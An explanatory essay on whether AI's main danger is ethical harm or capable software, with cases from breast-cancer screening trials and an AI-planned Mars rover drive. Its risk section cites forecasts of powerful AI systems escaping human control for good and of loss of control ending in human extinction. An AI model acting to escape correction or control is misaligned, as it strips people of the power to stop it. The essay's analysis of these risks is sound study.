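# Whether the main risk from AI is ethical harm or software that outperforms people

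## What the claim says and how cases can test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as reading an X-ray, translating a letter or steering a vehicle. Some AI already outperforms people at its task. AI has also generated fake court cases that a lawyer then cited, and criminals have used it to imitate other people's voices.

Researchers and commentators disagree about the main danger of AI. Some think it is unfair, careless or dishonest use, and that software that does a task better than people is mostly a benefit. Others think software that outperforms people at most tasks would itself be the greatest danger. The answer affects what governments regulate, what research gets funded, and whether a harmful system should be improved or held back.

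### The argument

Set out in steps, the case for ethical harm as the main danger runs like this:

1. Where software has outperformed people, it has helped. It finds disease on medical scans, and it drives rovers on Mars, where no person can go.
2. The recorded harms of AI come from bad design and bad use.
3. So the main danger of AI is ethical harm, and software that outperforms people is mostly a benefit.

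Examples for both premises are easy to find. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) cites image software that flags high-risk cases a radiologist might miss. It also cites halicin and abaucin, two antibiotics researchers found with the help of AI, which kill some bacteria resistant to older drugs. For harm, it cites a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on the patient's race or gender. It also describes the lawyer who cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. A US federal court fined him $5,000 in 2023.

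### The terms

*Outperforming people* means doing a task better than people in at least one of three senses: more accurately, faster or at larger scale, or where no person can act. Software that catches a tumour the radiologist overlooked is more accurate. Software that searches millions of candidate drugs for a few worth testing works at larger scale, and a rover on Mars works where nobody can. Doing better in one sense doesn't imply doing better in another, since a program can translate a thousand pages in a minute but translate them badly.

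*Ethical harm* is harm to people's rights, fair treatment, livelihood, privacy or safety that results from how people design, sell or use AI. It includes wider social harm, such as widespread fabricated news before an election, and *misuse*, which is harm that someone deliberately causes with AI.

A *narrow system* does one bounded task, such as marking suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). A *general system* can do many unrelated tasks, including planning and acting over long periods. An *AI agent* is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Superintelligence* is a hypothetical general system that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. An October 2026 opinion column in ITWeb fairly objects that this last term treats speed, recall, reasoning and judgement as one property that engineers can simply increase.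 A system's effects still depend on what it can do, whether or not people call it intelligent.

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system whose actions they do not want. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People could lose control of a system that then does only modest damage, and a nuclear war could be an existential catastrophe without involving AI.

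### Two gaps

Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because the argument extrapolates from narrow systems to general ones and from the record so far to the future.

Scan readers and self-driving rovers are narrow systems. Software that reads mammograms only marks the image, and a doctor decides what to do about the marks. Perhaps its skill has done little damage because it can't do anything else. A general system that plans, writes code and operates other software isn't limited in this way, so good results from scan readers are weak evidence about its safety.

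A few years ago this gap seemed to have little practical importance. In *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* (2023), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits wrote that existing AI carried out specific tasks, did not make broad judgments, and had no autonomous access to enough critical infrastructure to cause a catastrophe. The point about specific tasks is now out of date. According to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the AI company Anthropic said in August 2026 that its systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only general direction from people, up from 1% in March. A company's figure about its own product deserves some caution, but research and development is hardly one bounded task.

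Narrow AI may also be less safe than the argument requires. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued that AI could conceivably lead to human extinction without reaching human-level intelligence or fully general reasoning. They also said that the AI of 2020 posed no such risk because its abilities and scope were too limited. In their view, the main concern is how much a system can affect, and generality is only one way for it to have a large effect.

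The inference from past to future has a different weakness, because a record of harms can only cover systems that have existed. If some kind of harm appears only above a certain level of ability, years of data from less capable systems won't show it. Extinction is the extreme case, because anyone alive to check the record will find no extinction in it, however likely one was. Jecker and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that forecasts of existential risk from AI cannot draw on empirical evidence, and they quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI as a global risk, as saying that there are no actuarial tables for it as there are for asteroid strikes.

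A hole in the argument for one conclusion doesn't establish the opposite one, though, and frightening forecasts have a poor record of their own. The ITWeb column recalls the year-2000 date problem, when people predicted a computer-induced apocalypse and engineers turned out to have a repairable fault on their hands. (The example is less comforting than it looks. The repair took a great deal of work, and people did that work because they expected trouble.)

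### Who holds which view

Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, and her four co-authors hold the claim in a mild form. They do not dismiss existential risk. They adopt a standard definition of it from Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković and say that people should take it seriously "alongside other urgent ethics concerns". Their complaint is about proportion. They want four things in view at once:

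- an autonomous AI able to wipe out humanity;
- threats of similar size that have nothing to do with AI, such as nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and drug-resistant microbes;
- the harms of AI that are happening now, of which they name biased algorithms, fabricated information, the displacement of human creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy;
- very large benefits, such as faster drug development.

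Jecker and colleagues also ask who is sounding the alarm. They point to the technology industry and to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of the present. The industry profits from AI, so it has a conflict of interest when it leads debates about AI ethics. Jecker and colleagues object that longtermism's leading voices come from too small and uniform a group to speak for humanity. They add that summing welfare across all people, as longtermists do, is a characteristically Western way to reason and undervalues the family and community ties that many other traditions put first. In a University of Washington press release, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker says that most people in the industry need not worry that a biased algorithm will deny them a job, a loan or parole.

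Parts of this case rest on assertion. Jecker and colleagues call it "plausible" that the threats unrelated to AI are at least as likely as AI to reach existential scale, and "reasonable" to think the great benefits are at least as likely as the great risks, but they don't estimate any of these likelihoods. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a warning, but the warning may still be true.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 article in *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and other AI researchers, goes further. It grants that extinction through a rogue superintelligence is "not an impossibility" but calls it extremely unlikely, mostly because of what such a system would need from the physical economy, and concludes that it does not deserve to be a global priority. The researchers would prioritize mass surveillance, economic disruption, the concentration of wealth and power,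 biased models, badly designed systems in critical roles and, perhaps above all, people who use AI to manipulate other people. They write that superintelligence is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for AI to do real harm. For example, a flawed and rather stupid program in charge of nuclear missiles could kill millions.

That is correct, but something can be the main cause of a harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. Smoking, for example, is the main cause of lung cancer, though some smokers never get the disease and some nonsmokers do. The fact that weak software can be deadly shows that weakness doesn't guarantee safety, but it leaves open whether great ability would add a further danger.

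Richards and colleagues were responding to a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the researchers whom the press calls the godfathers of AI. The statement is a claim about what deserves attention. It gives no probability of extinction and does not rank extinction above other dangers of AI. Jecker and colleagues could accept something close to it if the other risks got their share of attention, whereas Richards and colleagues specifically reject calling the risk a "global priority".

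By autumn 2026 both sides held their positions more firmly. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who had just received a Right Livelihood Award for her work on the industry's harms, gave the critics' case in a Democracy Now! interview on 1 October, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She thinks the real subject is "faulty, unreliable systems" that company heads market as superintelligent while they lobby to regulate themselves and avoid liability under existing law. She considers the talk of existential risk overblown. Gebru reaches the argument's conclusion without its first premise, that software which outperforms people is a good thing, because her complaint is that the products fall short of the advertising.

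Days earlier, 22 researchers had published the opposing case, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. Hinton and Bengio are among them, and so are Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. InfoCom reports that the industry authors signed in a personal capacity. An intelligence explosion, in their sense, is a feedback loop. AI systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, the better systems speed up the research again, and years of progress shrink to months or less. The authors fear three results:

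- abilities that grow faster than society can adapt, with AI-assisted pandemics, attacks on critical infrastructure and upheaval in the job market as possible consequences;
- powerful systems that escape human control for good;
- a small lead that turns into a decisive advantage for one company or state.

The Korean report *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협* (정, 2026) quotes scholars who warn that loss of control could, at the extreme, end in human extinction. They present an intelligence explosion as uncertain, since hardware limits, tasks that resist automation or diminishing returns to research could slow or prevent it.

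### What "main" can mean

These people disagree partly because they mean different things by "the main risk." The phrase has at least three meanings: the harm that is most common now, the harm that would be most severe if it happened, and the harm that most deserves additional work or money.

Ethical harm is the main risk if "main" means most common now, and signatories of the 2023 statement can accept this. If "main" means most severe, the main risk is extinction, provided that extinction is possible, as Richards and colleagues agree it is. Both answers can be right, so the remaining disagreement is over how much effort to devote to each risk.

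A common starting point is to measure a risk as probability times severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careless use of AI is certain to kill 1,000 people a year, and that there is also some yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people alive. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year, and the catastrophe is by far the larger risk. If it is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is 800, and carelessness is the larger risk. The two risks are equal at 1 in 8 million. The ranking therefore depends on a very small probability that nobody has a good way to measure, even before counting future generations. Richards and colleagues point out that if someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes the expected harm infinite, and the calculation is no longer useful for setting priorities.

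Published guesses at the probability vary widely. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median respondent gave 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, from machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than workers. The journalist Carl Franzen reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10% in September 2026. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told the *New York Times* that "we are very far away" from such dangers and that a virus escaping from a laboratory worries him more than an AI doing so. In the same article, *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026), the risk analyst James Hammitt observes that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new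 ones, which is why flying frightens people more than driving. Accident statistics can correct the error for cars and aeroplanes, but no such statistics exist for extinction by AI, so we can't tell from Hammitt's observation whether people misjudge that risk, or by how much.

Where effort should go depends on how much it would achieve, as well as on the size of the risk. Richards and colleagues note that an asteroid strike could end humanity and has precedents, yet societies spend little on preventing one because they judge it improbable and have more pressing problems. Jecker and colleagues offer a more practical approach here, defining risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability. A developer with a better safety culture reduces the hazard, safety work early in a system's design reduces exposure, and preparation for crises reduces vulnerability. Because the three factors multiply,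 reducing any one of them reduces the total risk, even when nobody knows how large it is.

### Four questions for every case

Single cases cannot supply the probability of extinction. They can test the two premises, and they can show how ability and harm go together. The same four questions apply to each:

1. Did the software outperform people, and in which sense?
2. Who was helped or harmed?
3. Would the harm have been smaller had the software been less able?
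4. What kept it within bounds, or failed to?

The labels "ethical harm" and "danger from software that outperforms people" overlap so much that the question about less able software is the main way to sort cases. Richards and colleagues count economic disruption and the concentration of power among the ordinary harms that deserve attention now, while Chan and colleagues count job-market upheaval and the concentration of power among the dangers of an intelligence explosion. Jecker and colleagues list the displacement of creative work as a present-day ethical problem, but they describe it as AI art "outperforming and supplanting human creations", so in that example the outperforming is the harm. Franzen worries less about AI that kills everyone than about people who use AI to oppress and kill one another. That is misuse, which counts as ethical harm, but a capable assistant is more useful than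 a poor one to a person who wants to build a weapon.

The ITWeb column argues that describing a system as having "gone rogue" hides the people who gave it its permissions. That is a sensible rule for assigning blame. But if it is applied without limit, even a total loss of control becomes an ethical harm, because people designed the system and switched it on. No case could then count against the claim.

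Asking about ability avoids this. The test is to imagine the software being a little worse at its job while the people, their purposes and the setting stay the same. A less accurate chatbot would have invented at least as many precedents for the lawyer, so the harm came from too little ability, and better software is part of the solution. Broad and Metz also report a fear that someone with no training could use an AI assistant to make a dangerous virus. A worse assistant would lead to less harm in that case, so better software adds to the danger, and preventing the harm requires limits on what the software will do or who can use it.

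The question applies to one harm at a time, because a single system can cause several. More accurate facial recognition will misidentify fewer innocent people but will also track dissidents better. The answer can also depend on which ability one imagines removing. The chatbot in the lawyer's case wrote fluently but got facts wrong, and clumsier prose might not have fooled him. A "yes" does not excuse anyone, because a harm can require both an able system and a person who misuses it.

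A harm that has little to do with AI's ability today may also come to depend on it later. Critch and Krueger expected that problems of fairness and accountability, which pose no direct physical danger while AI has limited reach, could threaten human survival once systems act on a global scale.

The first premise is most likely to hold in medical imaging and space missions, and the second in automated scoring of people, such as for credit or parole. Persuasion, jobs and computer security are harder cases for the argument because the software may do harm by doing its task well. The last case is a system that is better than people at most tasks. There is no record of such a system to examine, so any answer about it has to be a forecast.

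## Medical imaging: better cancer detection, with people still reading the scans

Breast-cancer screening offers unusually good evidence on whether software helps when it takes over part of a person's job. Women without symptoms have a mammogram every one to three years so doctors can find tumours while they are small. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram. The second radiologist catches some cancers that the first misses, but this doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

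Clinics first tried to ease this load with software in the early 2000s. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study of ordinary practices in which the software marked so many harmless spots that it didn't improve accuracy and made it worse on some measures. Newer programs learn what cancer looks like from large collections of labelled mammograms, and they do better.

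The main test of a newer program is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading. The two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large difference in the cancers found probably comes from the method of reading.

### How the software and the radiologists shared the work

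Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe the procedure. In the AI group it ran as follows:

1. A program called Transpara analysed the mammogram and gave it a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers meant about a tenth of all mammograms to receive each score.
2. Mammograms that scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist. Those that scored 10 went to two.
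3. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but they had instructions to read the image first and switch on the marks at the end.
4. The radiologist cleared the woman, recalled her for more tests, or sent a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. For the riskiest 1% of scans, the instruction was to recall unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

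An earlier Swedish paper, *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, explains how an older version of Transpara scores an examination. Two neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, search the images, one for calcium deposits and the other for lumps in soft tissue. Transpara then combines their findings and bases the score for the whole examination on the most suspicious one.

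The researchers wanted a low score to make the radiologists less inclined to recall a healthy woman, and a high score to make them examine the scan more closely. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias".

The radiologists often chose not to recall women whose scans Transpara had flagged. The program gave a score of 10 to 7.2% of the scans it analysed, but radiologists recalled 2.1% of the women. Even in the group with the highest scores, they recalled only 38.9%. Transpara flagged far more scans than there were cancers, and the radiologists kept unnecessary recalls low because they were free to dismiss its flags.

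### What the trial found

Radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading. That 29% increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0021). They also did 44% fewer readings.

Rates per 1,000 are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them to a programme that screens 100,000 women. In the AI group, screening found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, and 338 ÷ 53,043 × 100,000 is about 637. The same sum for the other results gives:

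| Per 100,000 women screened | AI-supported reading | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 637 | 496 |
| Healthy women recalled | 1,455 | 1,447 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 155 | 176 |
| Readings by radiologists | about 115,500 | about 207,500 |

AI-supported screening detects cancer in about 140 more women per 100,000, with about eight extra false alarms. The trial's 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, is wide, running from roughly 45 extra cancers to 250.

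The third row of the table covers *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, and their number is a measure of how much a programme misses. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports this result, which was the trial's primary outcome.

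The number of interval cancers lets us calculate *sensitivity*, the share of all known cancers that screening caught. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Sensitivity was therefore 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%, with AI support and 262 ÷ (262 + 93), or 73.8%, without it. *Specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

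### The 12% fall in interval cancers

The fall from 93 interval cancers to 82, widely reported in the news as 12%, was not statistically significant. The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, including no change. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval*, was therefore wrong to write of "significant decreases" in interval cancers.

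The researchers had set out to show only that AI-supported reading was not much worse. They decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20% in interval cancers, so the top of the confidence interval had to stay below 1.20, and it was 1.18. This result is useful because the method removes nearly half the reading, but it doesn't show that the method prevents interval cancers.

The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but the numbers are small and Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive results.

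The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Random assignment should put about the same number of cancers in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, which leaves 65 extra diagnoses. Some of these were probably tumours that ordinary reading would have caught at the next screening, so the women got treatment earlier. Others may be *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble, and chance will account for some. Sensitivity rises in all three cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

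The types of cancer found give mixed evidence. Hernström and colleagues stress that AI-supported reading found 58 more invasive tumours of 2 centimetres or less, and 16 cancers of the aggressive triple-negative type, compared with 6 without AI. It found no more of the mildest *in situ* cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. But of the 53 extra invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, the grade that looks least aggressive under a microscope. Both early detection and overdiagnosis would increase the number of grade I cancers found.

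The trial's outcomes did not include overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. It is still unknown whether AI-supported reading saves lives. The trial also covered only one region of Sweden, one make of mammography machine and one AI program. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a Barcelona radiologist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, adds that the trial's scan readers had moderate to high experience and that the researchers had no data on race or ethnicity.

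### Routine use in Germany

Results can be better in a trial than in everyday practice, so evidence from routine use is also useful. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, in which German radiologists used a different program in their normal work at about the same time as the trial. The study covers 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 screening sites.

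The program, Vara MG, labels some scans as normal. It also has a "safety net" that alerts radiologists to look again when they are about to clear a scan it rates as highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer. Radiologists in the AI group also caught cancers the program had missed, as further checks of scans it had labelled normal led to 20 diagnoses.

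With AI support, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and they recalled slightly fewer women. This agrees well with MASAI, but it is weaker evidence, because the radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the program. They used it more often for scans it had labelled normal, which contain fewer cancers. The raw rates were 6.4 with AI and 6.0 without, and the rest of the reported gain comes from a statistical correction for that imbalance. The correction is reasonable, but MASAI's result doesn't depend on one.

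More than half of the additional cancers were in situ (1.4 per 1,000 with the program, 0.8 without). The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Overdiagnosis could therefore explain more of the increase in PRAIM than in MASAI. Some of the study's authors worked for Vara, which makes the program.

### Is the software better than a radiologist?

MASAI can't show whether the software outperforms radiologists, because it compared radiologists who had the software with radiologists who did not. Software that is no better than a radiologist can still improve the result if it makes different mistakes.

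*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of Transpara used in MASAI on 117,709 old Norwegian examinations. That version gave low-risk scores, from 1 to 7, to 32 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. It also gave the top score to 90 of the 200 scans that came before an interval cancer, though about one scan in ten gets that score, so it is far from a diagnosis. A newer version gave low-risk scores to only 10 of the 737 cancers, so more capable software does less harm through this kind of miss.

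The evidence on software working alone is mixed. Ciurescu and colleagues combined nine studies and found that software caught about 73% of cancers and correctly cleared about 92% of healthy women. They judge this roughly equal to the performance of one radiologist and well below that of two. Results varied so much between studies that they advise every screening programme to test a product on its own patients first. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study they include, software alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists. But in a German study of more than a million mammograms, software alone was less accurate than radiologists working without it, Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) report in *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging.

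The strongest recent result in the software's favour comes from a team led by Google, which tested its own program on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* that the program caught 54.1% of cancers, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read the scan. Both figures look low because the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including many that may not have been visible on the original scan.

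Part of that advantage comes from recalling more women. The program would have recalled 6.5%, compared with 5.5% for the first radiologist. Anyone can catch more cancers by recalling more people, so higher sensitivity alone doesn't prove that the program is more accurate. For women at their first screening, though, the program would have recalled far fewer (7.1% against 11.8%) and found at least as many cancers. That is a gain in accuracy, at least on old scans where the program's results had no effect on anyone's care.

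The program performed less well in live use. Kelly and colleagues ran it on 9,266 new scans at 12 London sites without showing its results to the doctors who made the decisions. At first it would have recalled 11.3% of women in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, while the first radiologists recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had set the threshold for flagging a scan using scans from 2016, and the 2023 scans were different. Resetting the threshold lowered the rates to 6.7% and 10%, still above the radiologists' 4.7%. Nobody was harmed, because the researchers were monitoring the program and its results did not affect who was recalled.

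The program was faster than radiologists, typically finishing within 18 minutes of the scan, while the first human reading came two days later, presumably because scans wait in a queue. Software alone is sometimes more accurate than one radiologist and sometimes less, and there is little evidence that it is more accurate than two. Breast screening therefore only partly supports the claim that software helps where it outperforms people. The benefit is real, but the best evidence for it comes from software and radiologists working together.

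Some clinics are already moving away from having people read every scan. In a Spanish study, no radiologist looked at the scans that software rated low risk, which were about two-thirds of the total. According to cancer.fr (2026), this reduced radiologists' work by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also led to 14.8% more recalls. For diabetic eye disease, Sánchez describes a program that makes the diagnosis without a specialist. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease. Schiaffino and colleagues are more cautious about breast imaging, and regard the software as an optional aid that a radiologist may overrule without giving a reason.

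### When the software is wrong

A radiologist who is allowed to overrule the software is a safeguard only if she does so when it is wrong. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it, makes her less likely to correct its mistakes.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 46%.

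These numbers are alarming, though they come from a small experiment with planted errors and no patients at risk. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead even experts, but not how often it does so in a clinic, where good software is wrong less often and a missed cancer has consequences.

Sánchez describes two later studies with similar results. In one, readers' accuracy fell when the software missed a cancer. In the other, wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in how AI works. The evidence of harm comes from single studies or from designs with serious limits, so he still rates it as weaker than the evidence of benefit.

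In the MASAI trial, radiologists using AI found more cancers than those working without it, even counting every case in which the software misled them. The average doesn't show whether some women were told their scans were clear when an unaided radiologist would have seen the cancer.

Worse software would generally not do less harm here, because it would give wrong advice more often. But people tend to check a reliable program less carefully, so they may be less likely to catch each error it makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program makes 100 errors and its users catch 80, leaving 20 that affect patients. A better program makes 10 errors, but its users have come to trust it and catch only 2, leaving 8. Patients are better off with the second program, even though its users catch 20% of its errors instead of 80%.

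People can also ignore good advice. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors worked through written cases with or without the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, while doctors who had it scored 76% and those who did not scored 74%. The two-point difference between the groups of doctors could be due to chance.

### When the software is switched off

People who work with capable software may also lose the skill to work without it. The evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark adenomas on the screen during the examination. In one randomised trial that Sánchez cites, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and in 40.4% when they didn't.

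*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after they had become used to it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the software, and in 22.4% of patients examined without it afterwards.

The study compares two periods without random assignment, so something else may also have changed between them, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. More than a year later, Sánchez still had only this study to cite for the effect. The warning is serious enough to test in a randomized trial.

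If doctors do lose skill by relying on the software, this harm differs from most others in the field because it depends on the software being good. Even constant access to the software may not make up for the loss. In the Polish centres, doctors found adenomas in about 25.3% of the examinations they did with it, below the 28.4% from before its introduction, though the two groups of patients may have differed. The patients who would lose most are those examined during a computer failure, or by a doctor who has moved to a hospital that can't afford the product.

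No study has yet shown a similar loss among radiologists who read mammograms. Such a loss would matter a great deal, because under the MASAI method more than nine in ten scans have only one human reader.

### Unequal errors

A program can also work well on average but badly for some groups of patients. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found this with chest X-rays in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs in under-served patient populations*. They trained programs on large public collections of X-rays and counted how often each one called a sick patient healthy. The programs made this mistake more often with women, Black patients and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance scheme for people with low incomes. If a clinic used such a program to decide whom to see first, sick patients in these groups would be more likely to wait longer.

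The researchers built these programs themselves, so the result doesn't show that any product on sale had the same fault. They also used software to extract the diagnoses they treated as correct from old radiology reports, and some of those diagnoses were surely wrong. But Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) later found the same problem in a stronger chest X-ray model. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, they compared the model with radiologists and found that it missed disease more often in marginalised groups, with Black women among the worst affected.

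Breast screening looks better so far. Kelly and colleagues found no notable difference between the Google program and the first radiologist by age, ethnicity, breast density or the deprivation of the area where a woman lived. They could say little about the smallest groups. Among 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, for instance, the program seemed to catch slightly fewer cancers than the radiologist, but there were too few cancers to be sure. Many other studies don't check for such differences. Of the 26 that Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed, only seven reported results by breast density, although mammograms work worst on dense breasts.

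This harm occurs because the software isn't good enough at detecting disease in some patients. A program that detected disease equally well in everyone would remove the harm.

### Reading race from an X-ray

Imaging software can identify a patient's race from an X-ray, which radiologists can't do. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained programs to predict patients' self-reported race. Given two chest X-rays from patients of different races, the programs could tell which was which more than nine times in ten. The researchers tested obvious explanations, such as body size and bone density, but none accounted for the result. The programs still did well when the researchers blurred the images so heavily that a person could hardly recognise them as X-rays.

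The ability is harmless in itself, and the study doesn't show that any diagnostic program uses it. But a program trained to find disease could also learn to recognise race and use it as a shortcut. If Black patients in the training data were diagnosed less often, perhaps because they had worse access to doctors, the program could learn to predict less disease in Black patients. A radiologist checking its work would have no way to notice, because she can't see race in the image.

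Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported evidence of such shortcuts in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. Programs that encoded more information about a patient's race, sex or age tended to have larger gaps in accuracy between groups. The researchers could correct the gaps at the hospital that supplied the training data, but the corrections often failed at other hospitals. The programs that stayed fairest at a new hospital were often those that encoded the least of this information. Software that was less able in this respect would have been safer, and the people reading the scans could not have checked for the problem themselves.

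## Space missions: software that acts where people cannot

A radiologist can overrule breast-screening software before anyone acts on its advice, but Mars is too far away for people on Earth to do the same for many decisions made there. A radio signal takes about 12 and a half minutes to travel the average distance between the planets, 225 million kilometres. In December 2025, Mars was 362 million kilometres away, and a signal took about 20 minutes each way.

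NASA landed Perseverance, a car-sized rover, in Mars's Jezero Crater in February 2021. If an engineer on Earth steered it with a joystick, an image of a boulder would take 20 minutes to reach her, and her command to stop would take another 20 minutes to reach the rover. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover averages about 93 metres an hour on autonomous drives. At that pace, it would travel about 60 metres before the command arrived. She could order short moves and wait for new pictures after each one, but the rover would then spend most of the day standing still.

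Rover software outperforms people in the sense that it works where no person can act, but that doesn't mean it drives well by human standards. In December 1972, two Apollo 17 astronauts drove about 36 kilometres across the Moon in three days. Perseverance took more than four years to cover that distance, though it often stopped to study rocks.

Getting a rover across Mars involves planning a route and steering along it. People do the planning on Earth. *NASA's Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover Takes the Wheel*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, describes how specialists there study satellite images, agree on a route and transmit it as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. Software on board can steer from one waypoint to the next and avoid obstacles without human help. People have time to check the plan before the rover moves, but they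 learn how it steered only afterwards.

### The drives that Claude planned

For 28 years, people planned every rover route on Mars. For Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025, JPL gave the job to Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* together give the procedure:

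1. Engineers supplied Claude with data and guidance from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude analysed pictures from a satellite orbiting Mars, along with data on the slope of the ground. It identified bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features that matter to a driver.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path with waypoints, revised the path, and wrote the commands in the rover's own programming language.
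4. Engineers reviewed the plans and made small changes. They also ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 telemetry variables (the readings that a rover reports about itself) for signs of trouble.
5. They sent the commands to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

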